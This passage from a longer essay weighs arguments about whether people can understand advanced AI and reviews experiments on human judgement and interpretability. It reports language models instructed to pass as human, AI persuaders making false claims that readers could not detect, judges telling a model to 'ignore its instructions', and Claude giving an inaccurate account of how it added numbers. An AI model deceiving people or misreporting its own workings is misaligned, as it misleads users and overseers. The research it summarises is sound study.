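The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of mysteries. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be explained. Part of his case relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that one machine can imitate any other computing machine if it has a description of that machine and enough memory. A person with enough time and paper can do the same by following the instructions one at a time. So even a superhuman intelligence that runs on a computer could not compute anything that we couldn't. Its only advantages would be speed and memory, and we can make up for both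 by building computers of our own.

But running a program is different from understanding it. Someone can run Stockfish on a laptop without learning why the engine moved its rook. Doing the computations by hand would not help, since a person could work through all of Deep Blue's without knowing that the game was chess. Similarly, a clerk could carry out the computations of an AI system that understands a theory no human does, and still not understand the theory. If anything understands the theory as a result, it is the system the clerk is simulating.

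Someone can also write a program without understanding what it learns to do. Charlesworth adopts Knuth's test that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. Charlesworth adds that someone who writes a program that teaches itself does not pass. Programmers often write such programs because they don't know how to give explicit instructions for the task, such as recognising what is in a photograph.

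Deutsch can reply that he was talking about explanation, not just computation. He thinks people explain things by guessing and criticising their guesses, and that nothing limits how far this can take them. Turing's result does not show that he is right, though he may be. The evidence would have to come from the record of science, which is impressive but only a few centuries old. His claim also covers only what can be explained. If a network's behaviour depended on a trillion unrelated details, there might be no explanation for anyone to find.

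### More states than a brain

Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI will make decisions whose accurate explanations no human could completely understand. He calls this *incomprehensibility*. He pairs it with *unexplainability*, the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments is based on the number of states a mind can have. A system's state is the complete arrangement of its parts at a given moment. A human brain has a finite number of possible states, but there is no limit to how many a mind could have. The pigeonhole principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. So if a mind has more states than a human brain, the brain can't have a separate state for each of them, and the human will be unable to tell some of them apart. He concludes that a human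 can never fully understand such a mind.

This argument fails because we can understand some systems that have more states than a brain, such as a simple counter. Suppose a brain stores 10^16 bits, which gives it 2^(10^16) states. A counter whose register is one bit longer has twice as many. Every second it adds one, and when the register is full it goes back to zero. That sentence describes the counter completely. If it reads x now, we know that it will read x + t after t seconds, unless it has gone back to zero in the meantime. We could build one, because 10^16 bits is 1,250 terabytes, which would fit on about fifty large hard drives.

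Yampolskiy's argument uses nothing about minds except how many states they have, so if it worked, it would apply to the counter too, even though a counter isn't a mind. The pigeonhole principle does show that nobody can keep all of the counter's possible readings in mind. But we don't need to do that to understand the counter, because we know the rule that takes it from each reading to the next, and a system with a vast number of states can have a very short rule.

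### When there is no short description

Yampolskiy has a better argument, about the length of descriptions. A useful explanation of a decision has to be simpler than the whole model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. He compares this to lossless compression, which makes a file smaller in a way that lets a computer restore the original exactly. Mathematically, no method can do this for every file.

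The proof is by counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits. To shorten one by more than 10 bits, we must replace it with a string of at most n − 11 bits, and there are only 2^(n−10) − 1 of those. Each replacement can stand for only one original, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened this much. With 20 bits, for example, there are 1,048,576 strings and only 1,023 short replacements. So almost all long strings, unlike the counter, have no description much shorter than themselves.

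A trained network falls somewhere between these extremes. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Its many millions of parameters came from the rules, a fairly short training program and some random numbers, which a computer can generate from a short seed. AlphaZero is like the counter in that these inputs determine every parameter, apart from accidents such as the order in which processors finished.

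A language model's recipe is much longer because it includes the training data. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, or two terabytes in total. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens of about four characters each, the text comes to about 60 terabytes. Even compressed to a fifth of its size, the text would be six times as large as the model. The recipe therefore doesn't prove that the parameters have a shorter description, but it does show that most of their information came from the training data, which is largely text that people wrote and can read.

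AlphaZero also shows that a short description of a system may not help us understand it. We can't learn from its training program why AlphaZero gave up a bishop on move 20. Running the program would take a lot of computing and give us the parameters, but we still wouldn't know the reason for the move. Yampolskiy himself quotes the computer scientists Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, who distinguish the amount of information in a string from how hard it is to understand.

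To understand a network, people need a description of it that is shorter than the full list of parameters and uses terms they can reason with. The counting argument doesn't show whether a given network has such a description, because the argument is about all possible strings and training does not pick a network at random. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

### How accurate an explanation has to be

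Yampolskiy's demand for complete accuracy also needs examining. He imagines a neural network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. If the bank explains its refusal by citing only the two most important facts, he considers the explanation inaccurate because it leaves out the other 98 that contributed.

That depends on what the bank is explaining. A simpler system might add up points and approve anyone with at least 600. One applicant gets 350 points for her income and debts, and the other 98 facts could add at most 150. The bank can tell her that her income and debts ruled out a loan, whatever the other facts were. This explanation is short, easy to understand and completely accurate, and it answers her question without describing the whole model.

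Another applicant might get 460 points for his income and debts and a point or two for each of the other facts, for a total of 599. The decision about him may have no similarly short explanation. In a neural network, the facts also affect one another's influence, so it is harder to find out whether a few of them were enough to determine the decision. Yampolskiy claims only that "certain decisions" are unexplainable, and he could well be right. But he has not shown how common such decisions are or whether they include the ones people most need to understand.

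His own example of an ideal explanation is a proof. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that it can force checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has only one legal reply each time, the proof is a single line of play, which a club player can follow. If the opponent has three replies each time, there are 3^11, or 177,147, lines to check. A person could not sensibly read them all, but many of the defences might fail for the same reason, in which case one sentence could cover thousands of lines.

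Yampolskiy considers having the AI make only decisions that it can explain, but objects that the AI would then sometimes pass up the best decision. That is a real drawback, but a hospital or a court might accept it in exchange for explanations.

### Thirty-three thousand years of reading

The size of current models makes the problem look worse. A person reading one parameter per second without stopping would need about 33,000 years to get through a model with 1.05 trillion parameters.

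But geneticists learn what genes do without reading all of the human genome's roughly 3.1 billion letters, which would take 98 years at one letter per second. They compare many genomes on a computer, or disable one gene and see what changes. Hiring 33,000 people to read the model's parameters in a year wouldn't help much, since a single parameter means almost nothing on its own.

Size is a more serious problem if the parts of a system can't be studied separately. An airliner has millions of parts, but its designers divided them into systems such as the engines and the landing gear, and a specialist in one can ignore most of the details of the others. Nobody designed neural networks to be divided this way. If everything in a network depended on everything else, a large team could not understand it much better than one person could.

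We may still be able to leave out detail. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argued that the behaviour of some programs is computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, cites this as a limit on prediction. He also reports that the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, using cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules), found that some irreducible processes become predictable if we describe only their large-scale behaviour. Researchers would again have to find out case by case whether this is true of neural networks.

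### Predicting a better player

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that our ability to foresee the future would break down once machines became more intelligent than people. He said that writers of realistic science fiction had noticed this first, because they felt "an opaque wall across the future". The claim that a lesser intelligence cannot accurately predict every decision of a greater one is now called Vinge's Principle.

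Yampolskiy gives a short proof that no person could accurately predict what a superintelligence would decide. A person who could do this could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Similarly, a club chess player who always knew what Stockfish would do could play those moves, and would then be as good as Stockfish.

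This argument is convincing if the person has to predict every move in advance and without help. A club player with a second copy of Stockfish, running under exactly the same conditions, could predict the first copy's moves without being any better at chess. The player could also predict a move without help when it is the only sensible one.

The proof also leaves open whether we can understand a decision once the system has made it. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. Computer scientists generally believe that finding is much harder than checking for many important problems, though, as Charlesworth notes, no one has proved it. So people who would never have predicted AlphaGo's move 37 could still come to understand its purpose.

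Yampolskiy accepts that we can often predict where a smarter system will end up, as the club player can with the engine. He quotes several writers who think we can go further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied to Vinge that a superintelligence will shape the world to fit its values, and that its creators will be able to influence those values, so we can make a reasonable guess at the result if we know what the creators want. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that we can at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Arbital's contributors imagine finding a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could infer from these parts that the machine moved materials and energy, even if we didn't know its ultimate purpose.

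Bostrom's suggestion is the most useful of these if it works, but also the most doubtful for neural networks. A programmer can write the goal of checkmate into a chess engine, but a language model's developers control its parameters only indirectly, so the model may end up with a different goal from the one they intended.

Even a correct prediction of the goal may not be very reassuring, because, as Yampolskiy points out, there are countless ways to reach any desirable outcome and most of them have bad side effects. A passenger can correctly predict that a driver will get to the airport without knowing whether he will drive on the pavement to get there. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be completely safe but that we can make it safer, because some predictions are possible. This limits what we can guarantee about a system, but we could still know a great deal about it.

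### What undecidability shows about a particular machine

Some of the most quoted limits come from the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever, so the checker would be wrong in both cases. Rice's theorem extends this result to nearly every question about how programs behave.

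Yampolskiy quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, who say Turing showed that we can't be sure an algorithm has certain properties unless we run it. This is misleading, because Turing showed only that no single method works for every program. We can still prove things about many particular programs without running them. For example, we know that the counter will never stop. Running a program doesn't always settle the question either, since one that has run for a year may stop tomorrow.

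A language model is not a good example of undecidability. It computes each token by passing numbers through a fixed number of layers, so this computation always finishes. If the model accepts up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, inputs of full length. That number is finite, so in principle we could try every input and see what the model does. In practice this is hopeless because there are so many inputs. An AI agent that can keep notes and run indefinitely is more like the machines Turing described, but we couldn't use his theorem to work out which questions about that agent, if any, are beyond us.

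Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose rules a computer can check, has true statements that can't be proved within it. If we match an AI's decisions with mathematical statements, and explanations with proofs, it seems to follow that some decisions have no explanation. But he admits that the matching need not preserve meaning, and the conclusion doesn't follow unless it does. When a program refuses a loan, the record of its steps is a proof that it refuses the loan when given that input. There may be no proof that refusing was the best decision, but then the AI can't prove it either.

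Charlesworth wants a theorem that applies to real people. He thinks Gödel's does not, because it would require human reasoners never to contradict themselves. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a single contradiction would ruin the argument. People make mistakes constantly, and in experiments he cites, about a third of participants gave estimates of size that were wrong by roughly 30,000 per cent.

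His own theorem doesn't need this assumption. It applies to any "agent", meaning anything that gives outputs in response to inputs, provided that whole numbers can encode both. Either no computer program can accurately simulate the agent's responses, or there is a particular question about whether some program stops that the agent can't answer correctly, or both. If a simulation is possible, we can use it to construct the question. We write a program that simulates the agent being asked whether this same program stops, and then does the opposite of what the agent answers. If the agent never answers, the program runs forever, so the agent has still failed to give the correct answer.

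For a simple human parallel, suppose we ask Ann, "Will you answer this question with 'no'?" Whether she answers "yes" or "no", she is wrong. Her friend Ben can easily say whether she answered "no" once he has heard her answer.

Charlesworth applies his theorem to groups as well as individuals. If an AI system accurately simulated a particular group of people, that group could not completely understand it without outside help, given Knuth's strict standard of understanding. The theorem doesn't show this for an AI system that works differently from the group. He remarks that it might not be surprising if people couldn't understand a system superior to themselves, but he doesn't claim to have proved that they can't. He also notes that the theorem is true of a rock, which fails to answer the question correctly because it never answers anything. So the theorem doesn't measure how much an agent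 understands.

Yampolskiy cites an earlier theorem of Charlesworth's about self-comprehension and infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. This asks too much of an explanation, because a system could get one specially constructed question wrong and still explain every decision that anyone asks about. Also, only the system that the question is about is bound to get it wrong. A person who studies the system from outside, as Ben does with Ann, may be able to answer it correctly.

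## Experiments on how people judge artificial minds

It is hard to test whether some truths lie beyond any human mind, but easier to test Bakker's claims about intuition. If he is right, a few cues should make people see a mind, the same cues should mislead people when a machine supplies them, and people should not notice the error. Psychologists began collecting relevant evidence long before chatbots worked well.

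### Shapes, polite users and a game of catch

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel reported on the film of moving shapes that Bakker cites. Bakker says nearly everyone sees the largest of three shapes trying to keep the other two apart. This supports the claim that we read minds from very little information, but it doesn't show anyone making a mistake. Heider and Simmel planned the movements, so a viewer who sees a chase is picking up something they put there, and nobody comes away thinking the shapes have feelings.

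In the 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues asked people to work with a computer and then rate how well it had done. People rated the computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked. Nass reported that they later denied having been polite to a machine. They knew they were dealing with a computer, so the result bears on Bakker's claims that our social habits misfire with machines and that we don't notice.

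Bakker also relies on Cyberball, a computer game of catch. Each player lies in a brain scanner and believes that the other two players are people on the internet. A program controls both, and after a while it stops throwing the ball to the human player. Players feel hurt, and some of the brain regions involved also respond to physical pain. Bakker remarks that all this takes is some pixels and "a little fib". The fib weakens the evidence, because being misinformed about who is throwing the ball is different from misreading a machine. In 2004 Lisa Zadro and colleagues told some players that their opponents were computer-controlled, and those players still reported a weaker sense of belonging after being left out.

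Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA is the oldest of Bakker's artificial examples, and researchers have recently used it as a benchmark for modern systems.

### Picking the wrong one

In the standard Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a program at the same time and must say which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 such games of up to five minutes each. The players were 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All the language models had instructions to pass as human, and some also had a persona to play, an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports a further round with 205 people and fifteen-minute games.

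| Program | Judges who took it for the person, 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

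A judge who cannot tell the program from the person will mistake the program for the person half the time. The judges who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona were wrong much more often, so they must have detected some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This strongly supports Bakker's claim that machines can supply our usual cues and mislead us with them. The judges' most common reasons concerned style, such as a typing error, and many cited only a gut feeling. Typing errors and slang are decent evidence of a person unless someone has told the program to produce them.

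Most judges made small talk. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked badly, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about both. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the other party to ignore its instructions, though Jones and Bergen caution that the people who tried this may simply have been better judges.

ELIZA's low score is a reason to be careful with the stories about it, because a program can stir strong feelings in its users and still fool few of them when they can compare it with a real person.

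Newer tests have given mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted in advance that Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder. The results did not support this. In 36 games, judges made 17 correct and 16 incorrect final judgements, and were undecided in three. With so few games, though, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

People do better in other settings. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), human judges were right 72.1 per cent of the time in group conversations that mixed several people with several AI systems. The AI systems' messages were more than three times as long as people's, which must have looked odd, but judges were about as accurate with the less wordy models as with the wordier ones. No system passed the spoken version of the test in *Human or Machine?* (2026). Even when the scripts closely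 resembled real conversations, judges could identify the systems by their synthetic voices. So far, the clearest failures of human judgement have come in typed, one-to-one conversations with a model that someone has instructed to seem ordinary.

### Does it feel anything?

People may know that they are talking to a program and still believe that it has experiences. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a representative survey in which about 20 per cent of US adults judged that sentient AI already exists. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents, and about two-thirds gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious. But *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports low estimates from a May 2024 survey that asked how likely it was that any AI system already had subjective experience. The median answer was 5 per cent among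 825 US adults and 1 per cent among 582 AI researchers.

These figures are closer than they look. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance that AI has experiences is among the two-thirds in Colombatto and Fleming's study who don't rule it out, but would probably say no if asked whether sentient AI exists. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public's average estimate was 16 per cent, three times the median, because a minority gave much higher figures. Most Americans apparently don't rule out that AI has experiences, and perhaps one in five believes it does.

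Some of the cues behind these beliefs are easy to produce. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, which compares judgements about animals with judgements about AI, people see more consciousness in a chatbot that uses phrases such as "I might be wrong", adopts an emotional tone or refers to its own past. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion mattered more than apparent knowledge. A company can train a model to show or suppress such signs, so they are poor evidence of what the model is like inside. This fits Bakker's view well. But the same survey found that a cue that made some people more inclined to see consciousness made others less inclined to. That result fits poorly with the phrase Bakker borrows for our automatic social responses, "Darwinian buttons", which implies that a cue affects different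 people in the same way.

*The Embodied Hijack*, which reviews this research from an evolutionary angle, reports that people go on seeing minds in artificial systems even after researchers have told them what the systems are. Users also ascribe beliefs and goals to systems that they admit have neither. Bakker's comparison with the Necker cube suggests that he would expect this. Some of these attributions may be harmless shorthand, however. A club chess player who says that the engine wants the centre of the board has a convenient way to predict its moves and need not believe that it has desires.

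A larger difficulty is that these surveys can show that people respond to surface cues, but nobody can mark the answers right or wrong without first settling whether the system is conscious. In the same survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most AI researchers did not think so for any of the tasks on the list. The public's belief may come from having met only human therapists before chatbots, so that subjective experience and skill had always come together. That alone doesn't tell us whether the skill requires the experience.

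### Guessing what a model will get right

Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people on Prolific how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and invited them to revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, using questions from 79 sets of test material that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

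For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were consistent enough for a fairly small language model to learn to predict them from the text of the questions. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises the findings as showing that people are good at using a human's performance on one task to predict how that human will do on another, but poor at doing the same for a language model. It also cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for a model too.

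An example adapted from Vafa and colleagues shows why this matters. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user tries both and correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that B can do mathematics in general. Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind. She gives A only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. She gives B all 300 and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong.

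If each right answer adds 1 point and each wrong answer subtracts c points, A gives her 100 points and B gives her 200 − 100c. B is the worse choice whenever c is greater than 1, although it can answer every question that A can. Vafa and colleagues found this pattern with real models. When the penalty for mistakes was low, larger models served people better, but when it was high, the largest models could serve them worse, because a few good answers made people too confident. The researchers calculated this from their data on how people generalise. They did not observe anyone delegating real work to a model, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

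Of all these experiments, this one most directly tests Bakker's premise about shared biology. A correct answer is a good guide to what else a person knows but a poor guide to what else a model can do. Shared biology may not be the reason for this difference, however. Nearly everyone who can do multivariable calculus was taught single-variable calculus first, and schooling explains that better than evolution does.

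### How far people can be moved

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on Bakker's worry about manipulation. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

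The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The AI systems shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI system increased it by about 21p.

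The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it only tied with the debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their minds.

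The advantage came from the quantity of information rather than any obvious mastery of secret social signals, so it does not quite match Bakker's prediction. People rated the slower AI system as more human-like than the fast one, though it persuaded them less. But the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong, or that more claims may just give each listener a better chance of hearing one that appeals to them. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

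The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A system that talks to the same people every day might do more, but these experiments did not test that.

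Before a second attempt, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI system, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made over 50 per cent more checkable claims, but their improvement of 1.0 point could easily have been chance, and they still trailed by 4.1 points. The debaters could see what the system was doing but could not type as fast, so this result should not be counted as a failure to understand it.

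### What practice changes

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether feedback helps people tell AI-generated text from human writing. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, each pair with one passage by a person and one by the language model GPT-4o, and asked them to pick the human one. Random guessing would be right half the time. People who learned their results only at the end were right 55.4 per cent of the time, compared with 65.1 per cent for those told after each pair whether they were right. If evolution had set a fixed limit on how well people can judge artificial systems, practice should not have helped much.

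The second group, which got feedback, improved even though nobody told them what to look for. Each further trial raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5 per cent, more than doubling them over the session. At that rate, someone who began with even odds would end up right about 70 per cent of the time. People in both groups tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, but those who got feedback seem to have relied on this less.

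Without feedback, the results on confidence match the blindness that Bakker calls heuristic neglect. People made the most errors when they felt most certain, and they did worse than chance at the highest level of confidence. With feedback, the problem largely disappeared within a single session, so the blindness is real but, at least in this task, easy to correct.

Mere exposure to AI helps less reliably. In the spoken Turing test, the people most familiar with AI identified the speaker correctly 78.8 per cent of the time and the least familiar 64.2 per cent, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from knowing about language models or using chatbots often. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites research indicating that familiarity may even make people more likely to see consciousness in chatbots.

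Predicting where a system will fail also seems harder to learn than recognising its prose. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence to the contrary. That counts in Bakker's favour, although watching a system's results is a weak form of training. An engineer who has to rely on a system would record its failures and look for a pattern.

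Almost all the participants in these experiments were volunteers who had a few minutes, a screen of text and no tools. Many were recruited through Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports substantial differences between Prolific users' attitudes to AI and those of a nationally representative sample. The systems also change quickly. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen could test it in longer conversations. The results are good evidence of how untrained people intuitively judge particular systems, but they don't show what scientists could learn by studying those systems.

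## What researchers find when they look inside neural networks

The volunteers in those experiments saw only what a system wrote, but interpretability researchers can read every number a neural network computes, switch off parts of the network and watch what changes. If trained networks are unintelligible to us, this work should produce little except more numbers, but if they are only unfamiliar, researchers should sometimes come to understand mechanisms that first seemed strange.

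### Adding on a clock

One of the most fully explained networks dates from 2023, a long time ago in this field. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

On an ordinary clock, each hour is a step of 30 degrees. To find the time 7 hours after 8 o'clock, we take 8 + 7 = 15 steps, or 450 degrees. A full turn is 360 degrees, which leaves 90, so the answer is 3 o'clock.

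The network learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so that 100 + 20 came to 7. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all of those right but most of the others wrong, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too, though nobody had given it a rule.

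Nanda and colleagues noticed that activity in every part of the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. This suggested that it was using waves. We can describe where a clock hand points with two numbers, the cosine of its angle (how far the tip is above the centre) and the sine (how far it is to the right). The network converts the numbers a and b into sines and cosines, then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, in which w is the angle of one step:

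- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On the ordinary clock, 8 has a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.866, and 7 has a cosine of −0.866 and a sine of −0.5. The first line gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The hand is therefore level with the centre and fully to the right, at 3 o'clock.

To turn this position into an answer, the network gives every candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. On the ordinary clock, 3 scores 1, 4 scores 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

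On a clock with 113 hours, a hand that went round once as the number ran through all 113 values would barely separate neighbouring answers, because the right answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. The network instead adds up the scores from five faster hands, which go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times over the same range. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

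An explanation like this could fit by coincidence, so the researchers tested it. When they removed the five waves from the network, its performance fell to chance. When they removed everything at other frequencies, it did slightly better than before. When they replaced the network's scores with ones calculated from the formula, its error on new sums fell to about a fifth of what it had been, because the formula left out parts of the scores that had been adding to the error.

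Nanda and colleagues also found that the network learned addition more gradually than its performance suggested. The waves had been growing for some time before its performance suddenly improved, which happened when training removed the memorised answers.

Hardly anyone would think of adding numbers this way, yet a reader who remembers some trigonometry can follow every step. This is full mechanistic understanding, and it also gives people the reason for each answer. But the network was tiny and did only one thing. Networks that learn the same task under different training settings can also end up with different methods, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts, so researchers cannot assume that what they learn about one network applies to another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how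 training reliably produces the waves from random starting values.

Researchers found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger language model that nobody had trained specifically to add. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the AI research company Goodfire, describes how the model works out which month comes six months after August. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February. The model represents each number by its position on several circles, which give the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 8 + 6, the circle for 2 gives 0, so the answer is even, and the circle for 10 gives 4, so it ends in 4. The circle for 100 shows roughly how large the answer is.

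Goodfire could change the month in the model's answer by moving the sum around these circles, but only after making the signal many times stronger than normal. It calls its account incomplete for that reason. The mechanism had looked alien in 2023, but Goodfire says it knew to look for it because earlier work had shown that language models represent numbers on circles, and that it would not have found it otherwise.

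### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Most of what language models do is harder to trace than this. A single unit in a network typically responds to many unrelated things, so labelling units one by one explains little. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable stand-in for part of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It had 30 million "features", each active on relatively few inputs. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, traced which features influenced which, and checked the results by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

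Researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits to determine that the sum ends in 5, as it must when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Claude answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found the same two routes in this longer conversation and no sign of the method Claude described. They think the mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add by having its parameters adjusted in training until the sums came out right.

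Claude's answer is a good justification, because carrying the 1 does show that 95 is correct, but it is false as a report of what happened inside the model. Someone who asks a chatbot "how did you get that?" may mistake a justification for a report of the model's actual process, and can't tell the difference from the wording. Humans are not obviously better at this, since fielders can't explain how they catch a ball either. Anthropic makes the same comparison and concludes that researchers have to look inside the model.

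The addition study also shows that a mechanism can be odd and still make sense. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in some texts that contained no sums, including a list of references with an entry for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Its activity there looked like an error at first, but after some investigation the researchers found that the model was using arithmetic to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helped the model predict the final 5. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

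### What a model can put into words

Claude may be wrong about how it does addition and still report other things about itself accurately. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's internal activity that the model can report. For each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to find patterns that make a word available to the model in general, even if the model never uses that word.

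Claude completes the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" isn't in the phrase or the answer, but the researchers found the pattern for it inside the model. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping patterns this way produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in two of the models and 54 per cent in a smaller one. Claude could sometimes report such patterns too. The researchers told it that someone might have planted a thought in it and asked what it noticed. In most trials, it named the concept they had added, such as lightning.

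Researchers also gave Claude the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The patterns for 21, 42 and 49 appeared inside it in the order the calculation requires. Together with the study of 36 + 59, this suggests that a model may be able to report its intermediate results but not how it obtained each one. Nobody has tested this directly. People who do a sum in stages can also report the result of each stage, but not how they know that 6 and 9 make 15.

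These reportable patterns account for only a small part of a network's activity. They never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance, a common measure of how much the numbers inside a network change from one input to another. Much of the rest supports routine work. In one test, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, it chose Victor Hugo over Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the strongest reportable patterns altogether, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but it failed almost every question that required an unspoken middle step.

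People can understand at least some of the remaining 90 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues report that the features outside the reportable part mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping. For example, a model counts the characters in a line so that it can break the line in the right place, but it can't normally report the count. Researchers can describe this process perfectly well, which suggests that they can say more about a model than it can say about itself.

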